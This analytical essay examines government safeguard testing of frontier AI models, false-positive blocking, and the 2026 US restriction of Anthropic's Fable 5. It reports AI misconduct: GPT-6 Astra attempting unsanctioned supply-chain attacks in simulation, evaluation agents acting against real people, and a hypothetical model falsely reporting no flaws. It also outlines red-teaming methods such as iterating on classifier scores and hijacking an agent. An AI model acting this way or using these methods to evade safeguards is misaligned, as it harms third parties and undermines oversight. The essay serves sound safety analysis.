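*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* also asks why, if hiding works so well, Anthropic didn't hide its cyber safeguards too. Fable could falsely report that it had searched a program for flaws and found none. A good reason not to do this is that a maintainer who received that answer by mistake would believe the program was safe and release it, whereas one who sees a block knows to look elsewhere.

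With the visible version, people can report a mistaken flag from Claude Code or the Claude apps, and API customers can file an appeal. One commenter on the post said they were switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The answer was so good that the commenter wouldn't have noticed the switch without being told. Under the original plan, Anthropic would therefore probably never have heard about it.

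## What do government testers examine, and with what access?

Anthropic or firms working for it produced most of the published evidence on Fable 5's classifiers. Two government bodies, which neither sell models nor work for clients, also test such safeguards.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. It started under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. UK AISI is a directorate of the British science and technology department. It started in 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

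Both test under voluntary agreements, so a developer can decline. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those already in place with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements cover tests before and after release, allow work in classified settings, and let experts from other agencies take part. Private testing firms can't easily match this advantage, since a tester who has read intelligence reports on how foreign hackers operate will probably choose better targets.

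By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST doesn't break that number down, so it could include many tests of what models can do and very few tests of their safeguards.

### Testing a model and testing its safeguards

Government testers run at least three kinds of test on these models, and only one of them measures safeguards.

| Test | Are the classifiers on? | What it measures |
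|---|---|---|
| Capability | Usually off | What the model can do for someone who faces no barrier |
| Conduct | Off | What the model attempts without being asked |
| Safeguards | On | What a user can get out of the model despite the barriers |

UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a capability test from December in which both models broke into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weaknesses. UK AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and it warns that the results don't reflect public versions with those safeguards running.

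UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a conduct test in September that had to be run with the classifiers off because they would have blocked the behaviour the testers wanted to count. Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. Another language model simulated every action, so nothing real was at risk.

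In a safeguard test, testers try to get past the active classifiers, but they also need an unprotected copy of the model for comparison. Suppose an attack gets the guarded model to produce a vague, faulty exploit. If the unprotected model writes a working one, the safeguards probably still limited the help the attacker got. If its exploit is just as faulty, the attack bypassed the safeguards completely, but the model wasn't very dangerous on this task.

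### What the developer hands over

Two posts from September 2025 give the fullest public accounts of government testing. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers its work with both bodies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) covers UK AISI's testing of biological safeguards and CAISI's testing of an AI agent's security.

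| What testers received | From Anthropic | From OpenAI (UK AISI's biology work) |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased safeguards | Several early versions of its classifiers | Prototypes of its safeguard systems |
| Less protected models | A range from no protection to full protection | "Helpful-only" models with some guardrails removed |
| Documents | Design details, known weaknesses, detailed lists of forbidden requests | Internal policy on biological misuse |
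| A view inside the safeguards | The classifiers' scores | The written reasoning of its monitoring models |
| Parts switched off | Not mentioned | Selected safeguards and the system of account bans |

Access to the classifier's scores lets testers see whether they are getting closer to bypassing it, while an ordinary attacker learns only whether a request went through. Suppose the threshold for blocking is 0.5 and a tester's changes lower the score from 0.98 to 0.93 and then to 0.61. All three attempts are blocked, but the tester can see how much each change helped and continue from there.

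Switching off one part of a system lets testers see more of how the other parts behave. If the first stage of a two-stage system stops 98% of a tester's attempts, only 20 out of 1,000 reach the second stage. With the first stage off, all 1,000 do. Finding weaknesses in the second stage early is useful because someone may later find a way past the first.

Anthropic gave the testers models with different levels of protection so that they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it step by step to stronger defences. It says the documents also helped the testers go straight to the areas most worth testing.

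This access makes the test harder on the safeguards than an ordinary attack. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the failures UK AISI found would have been much harder for a malicious user to find without it. A weakness found in a government test is real, but the time testers took to find it doesn't show how long a criminal would need.

### From a finding to a fix

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks. When they found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and sometimes built a special configuration for the next test. The testers then tested again. The two teams met about once a week.

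This produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI responded by changing the product's software, changing how it enforced its policy, or giving its classifiers extra training. It also tested its monitoring system on the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found.

A test set like that helps check whether an old weakness has come back. A good score on it is weak evidence about new jailbreaks, as was Anthropic's 99% figure in June, so UK AISI's continued search for new jailbreaks was a better check on whether the fixes worked.

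Some of the reports described product configurations that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation, rather than errors in a classifier's judgement. The testers found these because they tested the whole product as a customer would use it, instead of sending examples straight to the classifier. The eleven-month gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms was a similar fault, but those platforms aren't part of the public product, so even a thorough test of the public product would have missed it.

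Anthropic followed a similar procedure. CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of its classifiers before the release of Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and continued testing afterwards, with daily contact at critical times. They found several kinds of weakness, including universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some individually, but in one case it decided a patch would be too narrow and restructured its safeguards to address the whole class. The government teams also built automated systems that turn weak attacks into stronger ones. One of these systems had recently produced a universal jailbreak that Anthropic was still working on when it published the post.

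According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the company's safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal jailbreak was still possible, but it took sophisticated methods, and the testers set off a large number of moderation flags. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, whereas a real attacker would have kept losing accounts. The number of flags may therefore be as good a measure of protection as the number of hours, but OpenAI published neither figure.

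In its work on ChatGPT Agent, CAISI looked for ways an outsider could attack the user through the agent, whereas a misuse classifier protects other people from the user. CAISI found two software vulnerabilities that seemed useless at first because of OpenAI's other protections. The team combined them with a method of hijacking the agent to take control of the computer the agent was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A weakness in a classifier usually takes longer to fix, because the developer has to retrain the classifier and check what else has changed.

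### The published guidance

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, sets out five steps for developers. The steps are general enough to cover any kind of misuse, so the last column applies them to a cyber classifier.

| Step | What the developer should do | For a cyber classifier |
|---|---|---|
| State the requirements | Turn policies into claims about what the safeguards must prevent, and name the attackers it has in mind | "A criminal without expert skills can't get a working exploit" |
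| Make a plan | List the safeguards, including those that control access and those that keep the others working | Probe, second classifier, customer vetting, later monitoring |
| Gather evidence | Test with human attackers, fixed sets of prompts and automated attacks, and involve third parties | Bug bounty, recall tests, government testing |
| Plan to reassess | Repeat the tests as new jailbreaks appear | A new test for every new probe |
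| Decide | Judge whether all the evidence justifies the requirements, and let outsiders criticise the reasoning | Publish a version without sensitive details |

The requirement in the first step matters most, because nobody can judge whether "blocked in over 99% of cases" is sufficient until someone has stated what the classifier is supposed to achieve, and against whom. Anthropic did something close to this for Fable 5 when it said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of attack by top experts.

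The American counterpart covers more ground. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is a second public draft, which the US AI Safety Institute produced in January 2025 after a presidential memorandum told it to issue such guidance. A summary by TrustThink's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists seven objectives for developers:

- identify potential misuse
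- plan
- protect
- measure
- mitigate
- monitor and respond
- disclose

It recommends red-teaming for every developer of such models and has separate appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. The British steps are narrower and more useful for judging one set of safeguards, because they end in a decision about whether the evidence is good enough.

Neither list specifies how many hours of testing are enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025, several of whom work at UK AISI) comes closer to an answer. It sets out a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A hypothetical developer has a red team estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, then puts the estimate into a model of how many people would be deterred and how much misuse would remain.

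A much simpler model than theirs shows the idea. Suppose 200 people a year want to misuse a model, and half of those still trying give up after every 10 hours of failure. The number who last long enough to succeed is then:

People who succeed = 200 × 0.5^(hours needed ÷ 10)

A modest error in measuring the effort a jailbreak takes leads to a large error in the estimate of harm. If a jailbreak takes 10 hours, 100 people succeed. If it takes 50 hours, about 6 do. If the red team estimates 50 hours but the jailbreak really takes 30, then 25 people succeed, about four times as many as the developer expected.

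The risk estimate can also go out of date in a day, because once someone publishes a working jailbreak, others may need only minutes to bypass the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to keep updating the estimate while the model is in use, so that they can respond before much harm is done.

### What UK AISI found on Fable 5

Anthropic said in its launch post that the outside organisations it had engaged hadn't found a universal jailbreak for long tasks carried out by agents, but that UK AISI had "made progress towards one" in a short first round of testing. The jailbreak that UK AISI found within hours worked on single questions, whereas a universal one would have to work across a whole class of long tasks.

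It's hard to know how worried to be about "progress towards" a universal jailbreak, because the phrase gives no measure of how close the testers came. A hypothetical example shows how little a short test can establish. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes three separate breakthroughs, one after another, and each takes a skilled team 10 hours on average, with a constant chance of success per hour.

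| Testing time | Chance of at least one breakthrough | Chance of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 39% | 1% |
| 10 hours | 63% | 8% |
| 30 hours | 95% | 58% |
| 60 hours | Over 99% | 94% |

In this example, a team that stopped after 10 hours would most likely report progress but no universal jailbreak, even though it would almost certainly have found one within 60 hours. If the breakthroughs were harder, 60 hours might not be nearly enough. The result on Fable 5 is compatible with both cases.

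The testers' quick progress matters because the public bounty had received about 100,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak, and that figure alone would have made readers too confident. UK AISI's previous record also suggests that more time usually helps the testers. UK AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found some way around every system it tested, according to Computer Weekly. The time its red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours of human work needed may fall again even if the safeguards get no worse.

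Its published work on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, from September and December, doesn't add to this record because those tests ran with the classifiers off. The results make the strength of OpenAI's safeguards more important, but the tests didn't measure it.

### When a developer doesn't share the model

In September 2026 the voluntary system ran into a political problem. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said one reason was that "they're American companies". The stated aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models.

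Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, so the British testers did not have the less protected version of Fable 5.1 they needed for a proper comparison. The request became public two days after the companies released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, Ross Kelly (2026) called this the institute's second setback in a month.

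The official described the request as standing policy for every new frontier model, yet UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release that month. Both can be true if the US government had finished testing Astra first. But a tester that has to wait has less time before release and less chance of getting a weakness fixed.

By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American developers may now give UK AISI early access again, but are not required to.

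A developer can also limit a test in less visible ways, by choosing which versions to hand over, how much documentation to provide and how long the testers get. The close access that Anthropic and OpenAI described in 2025 took them a lot of work, including custom configurations and regular meetings with their engineers. Developers have fair reasons to hold something back, since design details could leak and their engineers have other work. But a company that feared a bad result could also be slow to answer the testers, and an outsider reading the final report couldn't tell that this had happened.

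### Staff, compute and secrecy

In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), Britain's AISI acknowledged that it couldn't evaluate every released model and had to choose which to test. Since then, companies have started releasing strong models every few weeks, often with different safeguards for different customers. A full test of one classifier can take months, as the work with OpenAI did.

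Computing power also limits the results. UK AISI has found that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent may use changes the ability that a test measures. The success of an automated attack on a classifier probably depends on computing too, because more computing allows more attempts. Testing with little computing would then make a model look weaker and its safeguards look stronger than they are.

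OpenAI has called for federal legislation that strengthens CAISI and puts the federal government in charge of testing the most advanced systems. It argues that no state can fully match the federal government's expertise, resources and access. The point about expertise is a good one, but OpenAI also has a commercial reason to make this argument, because it wants one national set of rules instead of several state ones.

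Testing without safeguards is itself risky. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that on 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine cyber evaluation. Agents with internet access and some safety filters disabled had acted against real people and organisations. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that it could resume most of its work. By then it had restricted internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. The pause was justified, but Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra while it was in place. During the pause, UK AISI tested Astra's conduct only in simulation.

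A test result can also be out of date before anyone reads it. UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release, then received a newer version that did better on cyber tasks and became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks. Safeguards change at least as often, since every new model needs a new probe.

Most of what the public knows about the 2025 safeguard tests comes from the companies. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a short post that refers readers to the Anthropic and OpenAI websites for details, and NIST did the same. Both companies were fairly candid, and Anthropic listed embarrassing weaknesses. But neither company's post gives the number of attempts, the hours spent, or how the success rate changed between versions.

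The obvious case for keeping attack techniques secret doesn't extend to figures such as how long each version of the safeguards took to break. A report that version 1 took 4 hours and version 5 took 31 (invented numbers) would give an attacker almost nothing, but it would let a customer or legislator see whether the safeguards were improving, and by how much.

### Does either body measure false positives on coding?

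The two government testers probably don't measure false positives, and neither has published a figure. The five steps in UK AISI's principles are for assessing whether safeguards prevent misuse, and none includes measuring a false-positive rate. UK AISI's list of safeguard and red-team posts up to September 2026 contains nothing on wrongful blocks. The 2025 accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI describe bypasses and fixes, but don't mention anyone counting the harmless requests that the repaired safeguards blocked.

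Anthropic worked with the US government on the classifier that allowed Fable 5 to return, but nothing public shows that anyone in government tested it on ordinary code. CAISI may have measured false positives privately, since it publishes little about individual tests.

UK AISI's closest work to this subject is in biology. In October 2026 it assessed a method for removing dangerous material from protein models' training data and called the method "effective and selective". "Selective" presumably means that the models kept most of their harmless abilities. Effectiveness and selectivity are the right things to measure, but the method changes what a model learns and does not block users' requests.

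*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers use shared benchmarks and report false-positive rates on benign prompts alongside the strength of their safeguards. It also recommends separate results for each major version on sale, because one model can come with different safeguards for different customers. The report is about biology, but these recommendations also apply to other subjects.

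Governments have a good reason to focus on misuse. Developers already want to fix false positives, because they lose customers when a classifier blocks harmless work. They have less commercial incentive to catch attacks that harm other people, so public money should arguably go toward catching those attacks.

This argument is weaker once government testers' findings are used to change the classifier. The testers report a bypass, the developer retrains the classifier to stop it, and the testers try again. Each round gives the developer a reason to block more, and nobody involved is responsible for checking whether the classifier now blocks harmless work such as writing device drivers. The developer may notice these false positives and still accept them, particularly if the testers' approval matters more to it than satisfying a few thousand programmers.

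### What a test of both would require

Testers would have to measure resistance and false positives on the same version of the classifier, at the same threshold. These invented results for two possible repairs show why:

| Classifier | Expert hours to a universal jailbreak | Harmless coding sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 6 | 1% |
| Repair A | 40 | 9% |
| Repair B | 35 | 1.2% |

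A body that measured only resistance would prefer repair A. Almost everybody else would prefer B.

Measuring false positives needs much less access than the other half of the testing, since an ordinary account is enough once a model is on sale. Early access would let testers find false positives before customers did. If they also had the classifier's scores, they could calculate the false-positive rate at every possible threshold instead of only the one the developer chose.

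Finding suitable sessions is harder. They should be long and include the low-level code that caused so much trouble in June. Customers' sessions would be the most realistic, but few companies would want a government reading their code. Public open-source projects could substitute, because their histories contain many thousands of real bug fixes that an agent could try to repeat. Government programmers could also contribute their own work. UK AISI's engineers have used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes on their own research platform, and sessions like those would test a classifier on real defensive work without exposing anyone's secrets.

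The testers would then need a rule for what counts as harmless. Using the developer's own policy is the fairest way to identify errors, but a developer could lower its false-positive rate by forbidding more in that policy. Testers would expose this by reporting blocked borderline work separately.

The number of sessions needed is manageable. Suppose a repair doubles the share of harmless sessions blocked, from 1% to 2%, and testers want an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. If they use different sessions for the two versions, the number for each is:

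n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

If testers run the same sessions through both versions, and the new one still blocks everything the old one did, about 800 sessions are enough. They only have to count the sessions whose result changed, and six changes in the same direction are unlikely to happen by chance. Sessions from the same repository tend to get the same result, so testers should draw sessions from many projects.

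Running 800 coding sessions after each repair would cost far less than weeks of expert attacks. Testers could reuse the set on the next version and on other companies' models, but they would have to keep part of it private so that developers couldn't train their classifiers on it.

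## How much power does a government test have over a release?

CAISI can test a safety classifier, but it can't block a model's release, and developers give it access voluntarily. In June 2026, the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes CAISI, acted as though he had much stronger powers. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, his order on Fable 5 was the first time the administration had made a company restrict access to an AI model. That makes the case the best available evidence of how much a government test counts when officials decide whether the public may use a model.

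### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about an unrelated matter. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* suggests that other companies also raised concerns.

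Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) asked why Amazon would do such damage to a company it had invested in heavily. GeekWire reports that Amazon has invested $13 billion since 2023 and plans to invest up to $20 billion more. Amazon stood to lose money from a shutdown, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the danger, although it also develops its own models.

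The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic on Friday 12 June at about 5:20 p.m. Washington time. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and had shut the model down by 10 p.m.

No government test is known to have prompted the directive to suspend access to Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had worked with the US government in the weeks before launch to attack the model's safeguards, so officials presumably had some results of their own. A finding by a private company's researchers, which reached the Treasury through a conversation about something else, had more influence on the decision.

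### The Commerce Department's letter

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick addressed the letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter mainly demanded that, until further notice, Anthropic get a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply.

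In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or any organisation incorporated elsewhere. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the demand covered foreigners in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Read literally, it also covered the testers at UK AISI.

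The order applied only to foreigners, so Americans could lawfully have gone on using both models. But AI companies don't normally ask for passports, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality on the spot, so it switched the models off for everyone.

Lutnick gave little justification for the restrictions. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, cites a Reuters report that the letter warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Bloomberg found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary. The letter set out how to apply for a licence, but neither report mentions a test or standard that Anthropic's safeguards would have to meet to get one.

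The legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulation he cited concerns military-intelligence users in specific countries, but his letter covered every foreigner in the world.

The essay's main objection is that answering a prompt may not be an export. Under the export rules, a company that shares technology with a foreigner inside the United States needs a licence only if it "releases" the technology or its source code. Someone who uses Fable 5 sees its answers but not its weights or code, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

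Commerce could reply that a foreign rival can copy a model's abilities by training on enough of its answers. The essay argues that this possibility shouldn't be enough to justify this kind of control over a model, because the rules exempt finished programs even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct their source code. This is a good argument, though Anthropic's repeated warnings that Chinese laboratories do copy its models this way support Commerce's side.

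Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, described the directive as an apparently significant new use of export powers. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the controls had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). No public record shows whether Lutnick consulted CAISI, which is part of his own department, before he sent the directive.

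### Recklessness or overreaction?

Administration officials blamed Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, said Amodei had refused to cooperate and the government had then reluctantly imposed the controls, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Senior officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them and had used export controls as a last resort. Bessent reportedly told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision. A senior official complained that the company's handling of the weakness had damaged the government's trust, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). By this account, Anthropic kept selling the model despite knowing of a hole in its safeguards.

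Anthropic said that day that the letter gave no details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It objected that such a finding shouldn't lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all releases by leading developers. It also found that weaker models sold to the public could identify the same flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate and said Amazon had flagged defensive security work rather than a jailbreak.

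Both accounts are compatible with Anthropic knowing about the bypass and considering it minor. The main disagreement is over who should decide whether a bypass is minor. Anthropic had very little time after the formal order, but the talks had begun earlier. The government gave it few details, but it had heard from Amazon directly and had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the directive.

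On the technical question, Anthropic has the better published evidence, because it tested its claim about weaker models and the government has published nothing in reply. Still, officials could reasonably have wanted a second opinion, since the company was judging its own product three days after launch and the underlying model was better at attacking software than almost any human. That is a reason for a few days of testing, and perhaps a temporary restriction in the meantime, but not obviously for a letter with no end date.

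According to The Decoder, a source told Axios that the escalation had more to do with the poor relationship between Anthropic and the government than with the security risk, and that officials disliked a "lack of seriousness" in how the company had handled the release. Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied any connection.

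### "Extraordinarily strong"

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and over the next two weeks the company trained a new classifier in close cooperation with the government. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested "both our prior and new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong".

CAISI doesn't appear to have published this verdict. The trade press took it from Anthropic, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* mentions only the new safeguards and omits the more interesting half of the claim.

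CAISI's silence proves little, because according to the Center for AI Safety, officials had told it earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. Anthropic would also have been foolish to misreport a government body's opinion on the day the government let it back on the market, so CAISI's researchers probably did say something like what Anthropic reported. But outsiders can't tell how long they tested, what they tried, or whether "extraordinarily strong" was their phrase or Anthropic's. They also can't tell whether this was a formal finding by the agency or the opinion of a few of its staff.

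Commerce blocked Fable 5 with the old safeguards and allowed it with the new ones, but CAISI thought highly of both sets. Taken at face value, CAISI's verdict therefore can't explain why Commerce changed its decision.

A hypothetical calculation shows how little such praise might tell an official. Suppose CAISI would call 95% of acceptable safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but would also say this of 90% of the unacceptable ones. If a new set of safeguards starts with an even chance of being acceptable, a favourable verdict raises that chance to:

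(0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 51%

A single case can't establish the real rates, and there are more charitable explanations. Safeguards can be very strong in general and still have one gap. CAISI may also have given officials a detailed comparison of the two versions, of which Anthropic quoted only two words. A statement that the old version let Amazon's bypass through and the new one stopped it would have been far more useful to Lutnick than the praise.

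Anthropic doesn't say when CAISI reached its opinion of the old safeguards. If CAISI did so before 12 June, Lutnick either overruled his own department's testers or never asked them. If it did so afterwards, the finding supports Anthropic's complaint that the withdrawal was unnecessary, but came too late to prevent it.

### What brought Fable 5 back?

Mythos 5 returned first, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter of 26 June in which Lutnick wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress". He noted that the company had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, and he had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place. Anthropic could now supply Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable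 Access* (Zafar, 2026) puts the number at more than a hundred companies, plus some government agencies.

Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so this order of events suggests that Commerce was willing to accept limits on who could use a model in place of a strict classifier. Such limits couldn't work for Fable 5, which anyone can buy.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June in a letter to Anthropic's Tom Brown, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). According to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to tell the government about any malicious use it found, to search for security problems and fix them, and to help write standards for later models. Fable 5 was back on sale on 1 July. An official told Axios that the heads of various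 agencies had gradually approved the changes (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

The government's test, the new classifier and the negotiations could each have decided the outcome, and the known facts fit the three explanations unequally.

| What happened | If the test decided | If the new classifier decided | If negotiation decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI praised the old safeguards as well | Hard to explain | Possible | Possible |
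| Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5 | Hard to explain | Hard to explain | Expected |
| Fable 5 came back only with a new classifier | Possible | Expected | Possible |
| Anthropic made wider promises | Not needed | Not needed | Expected |
| Agency heads gave their approval one by one | Possible | Possible | Expected |

Negotiation fits the evidence best, but the new classifier was probably a necessary part of the deal. Officials had publicly complained about an unfixed vulnerability, so they could hardly have let Fable 5 return without a fix. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, which gave them a specific result to cite, even if that result may not apply to other attacks. CAISI's test would then have reassured the agency heads that the fix worked.

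On this reading, a government test has more power to keep a model offline than to keep it on sale. A bad result for the new classifier would very likely have kept Fable 5 offline for longer, but a good opinion of the old classifier didn't keep the model on sale. This inference rests on a few letters, one unnamed official and a company's own account, and CAISI's results or a record of the talks could overturn it.

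The government probably didn't treat this particular hole as a fixed limit either, since Fable 5.1 stayed on sale in September with source-code searches open to everyone.

### The executive order of 2 June

A week before the launch, President Trump had signed an order that was meant to settle how the government would see such models early. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text of Executive Order 14409. It told several agencies to set up a voluntary framework within 60 days, which would work in this order:

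1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of cyber ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

The 30 days end with the model's release to partners, not its public release. A developer that planned to give its partners a model on 1 October could give the government access from 1 September. The order doesn't specify how long the public then has to wait.

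The order's classified tests measure what a model can do. The order doesn't mention testing safeguards such as classifiers, or measuring how much harmless work they block. It also doesn't name CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency lead the work, and they consult the Commerce Secretary through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

Thirty days is also short for testing safeguards, since UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards took months. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that developers can decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and the order provides no new money.

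The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later, Lutnick relied on export law to demand that Anthropic meet such a requirement. This didn't technically break the order, because the clause limits only what that section authorises, and another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched. The clause therefore doesn't assure developers that they can release a model without permission.

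### What Anthropic promised, and what OpenAI accepted

In its post of 30 June, Anthropic went further than the order asks. For models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, it promised the government early access to both the model and its safeguards, so that officials could test them before a broad release. It also said it would assign technical staff to work with the testers, provide computing power, and quickly report significant jailbreaks and the new safeguards it built in response.

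These promises would improve government testing a good deal if Anthropic keeps them, but they don't specify a number of days, and Anthropic didn't promise to wait for approval. It also asked for strong regulation that applies equally to every leading developer. Even on 12 June, it had said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic objected much more to how the government used its power than to the government having any.

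The government used the same power more gently with OpenAI. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI hadn't planned to restrict the model until the White House asked. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". OpenAI said it didn't believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), but thought it was the best way to reach a wider release.

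On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI. The episode took twelve days and happened before the framework in the executive order existed.

### Is this licensing?

In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare on 13 October, Adam Conner (2026) argues that the government testing arrangement is a de facto licensing system. Conner, of the Center for American Progress, a think tank usually aligned with the Democrats, asks which models the arrangement covers, who has seen its rules, and whether a developer may share a model with other governments.

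His fuller case is in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He writes that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step creates one, because the administration now determines what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. He treats the order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to other AI companies. OpenAI wasn't under any export order when it agreed to limit GPT-5.6, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two products in one evening.

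Conner mainly fears favouritism. He says a president could, in theory, secretly approve early access for his own party's national committee but not the other party's before an election. A president could also hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor in which his family has invested. Conner gives no evidence that either has happened. He also concedes that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

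People with quite different politics criticized the system for lacking clear rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it involuntary licensing as early as 26 June and said that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company had to do to get approval. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that officials had an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", as PYMNTS reports. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

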